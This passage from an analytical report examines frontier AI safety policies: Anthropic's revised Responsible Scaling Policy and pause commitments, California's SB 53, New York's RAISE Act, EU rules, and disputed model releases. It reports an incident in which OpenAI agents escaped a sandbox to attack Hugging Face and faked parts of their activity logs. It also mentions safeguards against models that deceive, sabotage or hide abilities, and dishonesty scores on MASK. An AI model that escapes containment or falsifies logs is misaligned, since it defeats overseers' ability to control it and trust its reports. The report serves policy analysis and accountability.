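| A model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Written case that the risks are acceptable | No case required |
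| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Start high and possibly go lower | Start lower and go higher if rivals do, or if Anthropic is clearly ahead |

What remains of the promise to delay is in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant those that could fit two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

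Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are about to build highly capable models. Anthropic and one rival are careful, but the other lacks strong safeguards. If Anthropic has no clear lead, the new promise does not require it to delay. Yet people most wanted the old promise to hold in a close race with at least one careless company. The new promise applies mainly when Anthropic has little to lose by waiting, and even if Anthropic delays while ahead, it may stop waiting once it believes it has lost its lead.

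### The roadmap and the risk reports

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals toward which it will grade its own progress. The goals include unconventional research projects on protecting models from theft, and a central record of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of misconduct by people or other AI systems. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it.

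By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching the security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both steps are easy to verify, but neither makes a model safer by itself. Anthropic could therefore meet every goal while its models remained just as easy to steal, which would be an example of the gap between means and ends that Ali and colleagues describe. However, Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should help.

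Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, the company must estimate the total risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, it must say so and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Williams and Freund write that no other frontier developer explains its decisions in such a structured way.

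Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so it largely controls when the requirement applies. It said in February that none of its models required a review yet, but that it was already testing the process.

Anthropic then revised the policy four times between April and July. Version 3.1 made clear that the company may pause in situations the appendix does not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, wording that allows a pause without requiring one. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of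 the world's few leading specialists.

Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people who see the full risk reports. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had promised unredacted copies to all staff with regular clearance, and relied on them to object if the public version hid too much. Anthropic now only has to show the full report to 200 employees, while the rest get a copy with minimal redactions. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. In return, it must now disclose every redaction in the public version. Two hundred people may be enough to catch a misleading report, if Anthropic does not choose only those least likely to complain.

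### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic says it had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but such unclear evidence was unlikely to persuade anyone else to do the same.

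Anthropic had also expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer. By February 2026, it thought they had moved slowly and were prioritising economic growth and competition. The safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

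Anthropic's central argument is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened.

A pause by a careful firm can raise the overall risk of catastrophe if it makes a careless firm more likely to build an extremely powerful system first. Suppose that whether such a system causes a catastrophe depends on which firm builds it first, with a 10% chance if the careful firm does and a 30% chance if the careless one does. If the two are equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 20%. Now suppose the careful firm pauses. The extra time halves its own risk to 5%, but its chance of being first falls to one in five, so the overall risk rises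 to 25%.

The pause has made things worse, as Anthropic fears. But suppose it also persuades the other firm, or its government, to take more care, and the risk from that firm falls from 30% to 20%. The overall risk is then 17%, and the pause was worthwhile.

So the argument depends largely on whether others would also pause. Anthropic's experience with ambiguous evidence suggests that they might not. Williams and Freund think the collective problem is real, but say that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, and could have prompted action. Giving up a large amount of revenue is more convincing than publishing a worrying report and launching the model anyway.

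The argument also assumes that Anthropic is the careful firm. If both firms in the example carried a 20% risk, it would not matter which came first. Staff at every frontier developer can believe that their company is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, no developer will stop.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold reached

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also thought the old policy gave Anthropic the wrong incentives. As Williams and Freund summarise the point, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Failing to declare it could mislead the public about the risk.

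This can happen without anyone lying. When the evidence is ambiguous, a team has to decide how much weight to give each test, and it knows which answer would stop the company's work for a year. The students in Schweitzer and colleagues' study overstated their results mostly when they had come close to the goal, and people assessing a model near a threshold are in a similar position.

Anthropic's own record shows some sign of the difficulty. Under the old policy, if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the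 policy dropped the threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, so outsiders still got much of the analysis.

Karnofsky's point implies that a harsher rule can protect people less. Suppose a company must pause for 12 months when it reaches a threshold, but admits reaching it only one time in ten. The average delay is 1.2 months. If the company must instead do only three months of extra safeguards work, and admits reaching the threshold eight times in ten, the average delay is 2.4 months.

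However, this is an equally good argument for keeping the 12-month pause and having someone other than Anthropic decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Version 3.0 made it less consequential for Anthropic to declare that a model had reached a threshold, but left the decision with the company.

It is still hard to decide whether a model has reached Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Since July, the threshold has counted as reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts as reached if AI is improving at twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to the research, AI itself is plausibly the cause, and progress seems likely to speed up further. A model that made researchers far more productive would not meet this second test if other factors kept the overall pace from doubling.

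In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR's researchers thought AI was responsible for much of the speedup. The estimate is close to the threshold but does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, because it covers one type of task and uses as its baseline a year in which AI was already helping. A company that wanted to deny crossing the threshold could find honest reasons to do so.

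### The critics' case

Anthropic could always revise its policy and said so from the beginning, but critics say its staff told people something different. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to a mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. When a sceptic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear. He has since said he meant only that the text set clear conditions, not that the conditions would never change.

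Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from the stronger impression. People who worried about AI found it easier to take jobs there, and outside critics had less reason to object. Some of them had relied on an earlier assurance that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep its promise in all circumstances. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but that people should hold it accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before a model made the decision unavoidable. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. They argue that keeping the promise and then using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its own models added.

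Anthropic did substantial work to build the ASL-3 safeguards because of its promise, so it goes too far to say that a promise a company drops once it becomes too hard to keep constrains no one. The next level required much more, and Anthropic changed the promise before meeting it. Nobody had stated in advance where the commitment would end, so a regulator who relied on the policy in 2024 would have learned only in 2026 that it did not cover the most dangerous models.

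### Rivals' clauses and pledges

OpenAI's safeguards also depend on its rivals. A 2025 clause lets OpenAI adjust them after a rival's release. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and that it would publicly admit the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 exception could apply sooner, when a rival was only about to pass a threshold.

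Clauses like these can let one company's weak safeguards lead others to weaken theirs. Suppose three developers have safeguards of strength 10 and a fourth releases a model with safeguards of strength 4. Each of the three may now drop to 5 and still say it is more careful than the fourth. Nothing in such a clause requires them to strengthen their safeguards again. Anthropic's new promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards could lead it to strengthen its own, but only when matching them costs about the same.

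In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported in its AI Safety Index that four firms had weakened their pledges to pause. The institute gathers evidence about each company, mainly from public documents and a questionnaire, and outside experts grade the companies. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so the grades may reflect a stricter view than most people hold, but anyone can check whether a company has changed its published pledge. The finding also fits Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks.

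Williams and Freund worried in March that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse for changes of their own. The index can't show whether any company did, because companies facing the same competition might have retreated anyway. OpenAI had already adopted its clause ten months before version 3.0.

### The share offering and the November delays

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest such offering on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in the preceding months, and some argued that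 it had pushed the industry closer to the kind of self-improving AI they feared.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still believes that a company can pull others towards better safety practices more strongly when it is ahead (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in that practice. But he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals follow the leader in racing for more powerful AI as well as in adopting safety practices, and that Anthropic's own practices are still far from good enough.

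The essay, published on 30 November, announced several delays that news reports tended to conflate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covered the pause in general releases of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this pause would last until the company had improved its classifiers against misuse. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring. The six weeks in CyberScoop's title refer to the initial training of the next model, which Anthropic put off from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better. The company said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

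Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It looks smaller in light of METR's estimate. If Anthropic now makes two weeks of progress each week at the previous year's pace, it could stop all work for six weeks and still make 92 weeks of progress in a year. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news could have affected the price.

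A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and be using its computers to refine them, as it would have done anyway. The outside evaluators who now work inside the company could answer this by checking how Anthropic used its chips in those weeks. The transfer of staff is harder to explain as routine. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

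Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in training. Nolan mentions that Anthropic was rumoured at the time to have used AI to find ways to break encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic may therefore have had a specific reason to be careful with its newest models, as well as a general wish to set an example.

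### Whether the pause counts against erosion

The delays are good evidence that Anthropic would still sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. Neither the promise it had removed nor the appendix on competitors clearly required them, and Anthropic announced them within two weeks of selling its shares. Holding back releases because the classifiers are not good enough is very close to what the 2023 policy required.

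It is much less clear whether anything binds the company. Anthropic chose the length of the delay, the standard its safeguards must meet, and the people who will judge whether they meet it. It also wanted to wait in November, so the delay doesn't show whether it would keep a promise it would rather break, which is when a promise matters most. In April, Mowshowitz had said he would admit he was wrong about the new policy if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. Six weeks is hardly an extended period, but an open-ended pause in releases could become one.

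After OpenAI's own delays in August and September, Anthropic also risked less by waiting six weeks than it would have a year earlier. This supports Anthropic's claim that a company can more easily be cautious when others are too. It also suggests that the companies might not delay again if a rival raced ahead.

Amodei has asked governments to remove some of that pressure. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing of models for severe risks. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He now proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. The gap roughly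 measures how much more Anthropic thinks companies should do under a common rule than it will do alone.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. If so, six weeks or 90 days would be far too short. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

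### What the board and the Trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an unusual body that could hold the company to its promises. In 2023, Anthropic said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its board. It also said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether development can go ahead. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This is their most useful power, because rivals' actions are the excuse that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use. Since April, the Trust has also been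 able to demand an outside review of any risk report and veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. Each year or so, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. But these measures can only enforce what the policy requires. An employee who thinks that a model is too dangerous to train has less to report now than under the old policy, because training it may no longer be a breach. (Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate document.)

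The Trust's main weakness is that it can't stop Anthropic from changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, but the board only has to consult the Trust. If the trustees object strongly, they can try to use their power over board appointments, but that is slower and more drastic than vetoing a change.

Williams and Freund suggest less demanding commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. The board could also require the Trust's consent and three months' public notice before any change that weakens a commitment. These requirements would delay the correction of mistaken commitments, but they would also prevent Anthropic from relaxing a safeguard in the same month that it had to meet it.

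## Laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

Anthropic could remove its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has more detailed rules. But SB 53 lets developers decide most of what they promise in their frameworks, which may give them a reason to promise less.

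### What SB 53 requires

The law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it counts as a large one if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only large developers must have a safety framework, and only they face the law's financial penalties. A start-up below the revenue threshold that hides an incident therefore breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

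The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The risk counts only if the model contributes in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The law therefore doesn't cover a biased hiring tool or a chatbot whose flattery puts one user in danger.

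A large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, such as how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and protects its model weights. The law does not specify the thresholds or the safeguards. One subject is the use of outside assessors, but a developer could probably comply by saying that it rarely uses them.

Besides following its framework, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. The law excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

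A developer may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should reduce unannounced revisions like those Zhu found in developers' frameworks, but a developer can still weaken a rule just before a launch that would have broken it.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty of up to $1 million per violation depends on how severe the violation is.

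### Incident reports

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens during a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

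The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 showed how high this threshold is. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and agents faked parts of their activity logs. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

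KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody died or was injured, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The second point is open to argument, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. But the state would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

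OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state is less likely to hear about accidents that embarrass a developer and have no outside victim to reveal them. Those accidents could be the most useful to know about, since they happen before anyone is hurt.

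### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of SB 53, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to stop them from making these reports.

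If a covered employee shows in court that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees covered by its whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety is not covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but probably not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

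The engineer's protection therefore depends partly on what the employer chose to promise. Suppose managers skip a safety test before a launch. The engineer can report a violation if the framework requires the test, but otherwise there may be nothing illegal to report.

SB 53 would also have done little for Dave, the ethics specialist in Ali and colleagues' study who expected to discover a serious problem around the time of a launch. Bias and most other harms that ethics staff look for are not catastrophic risks. The law does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, either.

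Nobody outside the government can yet say how often employees have used these provisions, because their reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Attorney General's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Several people resigned from AI companies over safety in 2026, but a public resignation does not count as a report under the law.

### New York and the European Union

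New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework and adhere to it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, and the law will take effect on 1 January 2027. The final version closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

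The most important difference is that New York will have a regulator that can make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services to do this, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad. If this authority extends to the content of frameworks, New York could require developers to name a safeguard for every threshold. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

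The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, follow it and share it with the Commission. Other developers must show in another way that they meet the same legal duties. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

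| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | European Commission |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
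| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

(The New York deadline and penalties come from the governor's announcement of December 2025.)

The EU's code also specifies more than SB 53 does about what a framework must contain. Every signatory to the safety chapter must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which developers can adapt, is based mainly on that chapter.

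### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused three developers of releasing models in breach of their own frameworks. Gallagher presents its case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group's interpretation needs checking against the companies' answers because it is the accuser, but the scores and most of the rules it cites are public.

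The dispute over OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model the company released on 5 February 2026. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy, that rating called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place.

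OpenAI answered that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxies, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work.

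SB 53 had been in force for five weeks, so the dispute was about the law as well as a promise. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably misread its own framework, that might excuse what it said about its compliance, but not a failure to apply the safeguards. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the rule before the launch and publishing its reasons. Instead, it used the safety report released with the model to explain what the rule meant. If regulators accept such explanations, developers will benefit from writing vague rules. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and applying the same approach to safety frameworks would encourage developers to write clearly.

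A second accusation against OpenAI is less open to interpretation. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. Forlini and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

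OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It did assess the models under that framework, but the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories in the newer document. Either OpenAI did not assign the tiers, which would break the framework, or it assigned them and left them out of its published reports. Leaving them out might be lawful if a "summary" of the results can omit the tier, but the tier seems to be the main result.

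On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. It later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

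A large jump in score does not prove this, because the same model can score much higher when it is given more computing time. But Google's promise covered increases in performance, whatever their cause, so its first answer did not settle the matter. Its second answer would settle it if the evaluations were thorough, which outsiders can't check without seeing them.

SB 53 was in effect by then, and Google was legally bound by this promise if it was using the framework to comply with the law. The law also requires developers to publish a report by the time they launch a new or substantially modified frontier model. If Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that report came a week late. No regulator is known to have acted.

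xAI had set itself the clearest rule. In August 2025, it promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said that the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for programming. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it acts as an agent on someone's computer. xAI's rule could have included an exception for programming models, but the company mentioned one only after a model had failed.

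xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That was within the rule, but a company that trains a model until it barely passes one test may not have made it much more honest elsewhere.

The promise about Grok Code Fast 1 was voluntary under California law, since the governor signed SB 53 a month after the release. The EU's duties had just begun to apply, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. California investigated xAI in 2026 over sexual images that its chatbot made of people without their consent (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)), not over the honesty threshold.

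The strongest known action by a regulator so far concerns the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. A subpoena could produce internal records that would help settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, if the investigation covers them.

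### Whether developers will promise less

Critics object that a developer will promise less if a regulator can hold it to the promise. Their main example is Anthropic. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Two months later, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary document.

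Anthropic explained in December 2025 that its voluntary policy describes what it believes best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. This is reasonable, because a company that had to treat every ambition as a legal duty would write down fewer of them. In the same post, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers couldn't quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. But it then kept its most important commitment in the voluntary policy, where the law was least likely to apply.

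SB 53 may still apply in part to the voluntary policy, because its ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic could face a penalty for lying about following the policy, but not, under that ban, for openly changing the policy or admitting that it had not followed it.

A weaker promise can protect people better if the developer is more likely to keep it. Suppose a developer voluntarily promises ten safety tests but, under pressure to launch, completes only half. If a law leads it to promise six and complete 90% of them, it does 5.4 tests on average instead of five. If it promises only four and completes them at the same rate, it does 3.6, fewer than without the law. This assumes that the legal promise replaces the voluntary one. Anthropic retained both, so its compliance framework could set a minimum beneath its other commitments.

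A legal minimum risks making it easier for a company to drop its commitments beyond that minimum, since it can still point to its compliance with the law. The timing of Anthropic's change is only weak evidence of this, because the company gave other reasons for it and developers were weakening purely voluntary frameworks before SB 53 existed.

OpenAI's experience partly counters the objection. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations, but the document also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. Both are among the four risks in the EU's code, and SB 53 does not mention manipulation. The EU's list probably led OpenAI to promise more than it would have under California's law alone. Because OpenAI made that promise in the document it uses to comply with SB 53, California could enforce it too. OpenAI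 then apparently failed to publish the tiers, which is a problem of enforcement rather than of weak promises.

Supporters of SB 53 consider its flexibility a strength. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, as arguing that AI changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that legislating early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They favour letting companies design their own practices and having government bodies verify the companies' claims about them.

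Anthropic's experience with quick biology tests supports this argument. The results were ambiguous, so a law that had made those tests the standard would soon have needed rewriting.

A law can let developers choose their tests and still require them to state what they will do after a bad result. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where companies follow rules written by an expert nonprofit under the supervision of a federal regulator. An equivalent body for AI could update its standards much faster than a legislature could, and no developer would write its own standards. New York's rulemaking office might eventually play a similar role.

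Verification is also the less developed half of "trust but verify". SB 53 requires developers to produce documents, but it gives no one the job of checking them before a launch. Outside auditors could do some of this checking, if the companies they audit do not control them.

### What a million dollars is worth

A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in just under eleven minutes. The law does not specify how to count violations. If a court treated each of OpenAI's three releases without risk tiers as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If it counted every missing tier separately, the maximum would be $12 million, or about two hours' revenue.

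Delay can easily cost more than that. A developer of this size earns about $960 million a week, so a one-week delay that lost it only 2% of that week's revenue would cost about $19 million. An executive who considered only the fine would break the rule and launch. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue, which no executive could treat as a minor expense.

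Gallagher complains that California's penalty is too small to deter developers and that the law leads them to promise less. These complaints are hard to reconcile if only the fine matters, because a fine too small to make a company keep its promises should also be too small to stop it from making them. Developers probably worry more about the investigation, the headlines and what customers will think of a company that broke a safety law.

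Lawyers inside the firm may matter even more. In Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews, a lawyer could overrule reluctant executives just by saying that a regulation required something. SB 53 lets legal staff use the same argument to make a product team follow the framework, whatever the size of the fine. But lawyers who take the framework that seriously will also want to write it cautiously. Higher penalties would strengthen both tendencies, so California would do best to raise its penalties and minimum standards together.

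### Federal attempts to override state laws

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. To override SB 53, the administration would need either a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or an act of Congress that displaces it.

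In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a law that, according to Gallagher, would override state AI laws without requiring developers to have safety frameworks or independent checks. In September, Mission Local reported that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. SB 53 remained in force in November, when Ziosi and colleagues described the federal government as still working through similar questions.

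Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state laws on catastrophic risk only if it enacts a rigorous federal system at least as strong as the company's own proposals. It has also argued that Congress should leave other state laws alone. SB 53 already allows California to let a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

Uncertainty about whether Congress will override state laws may weaken them even if Congress does nothing. Deng and colleagues found that companies often prepare for laws they expect. A company that expects Congress to override the RAISE Act has less reason to prepare for it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers' frameworks would again be largely voluntary in the United States, though the EU could still enforce its rules against companies that offer their models there.

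## New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software

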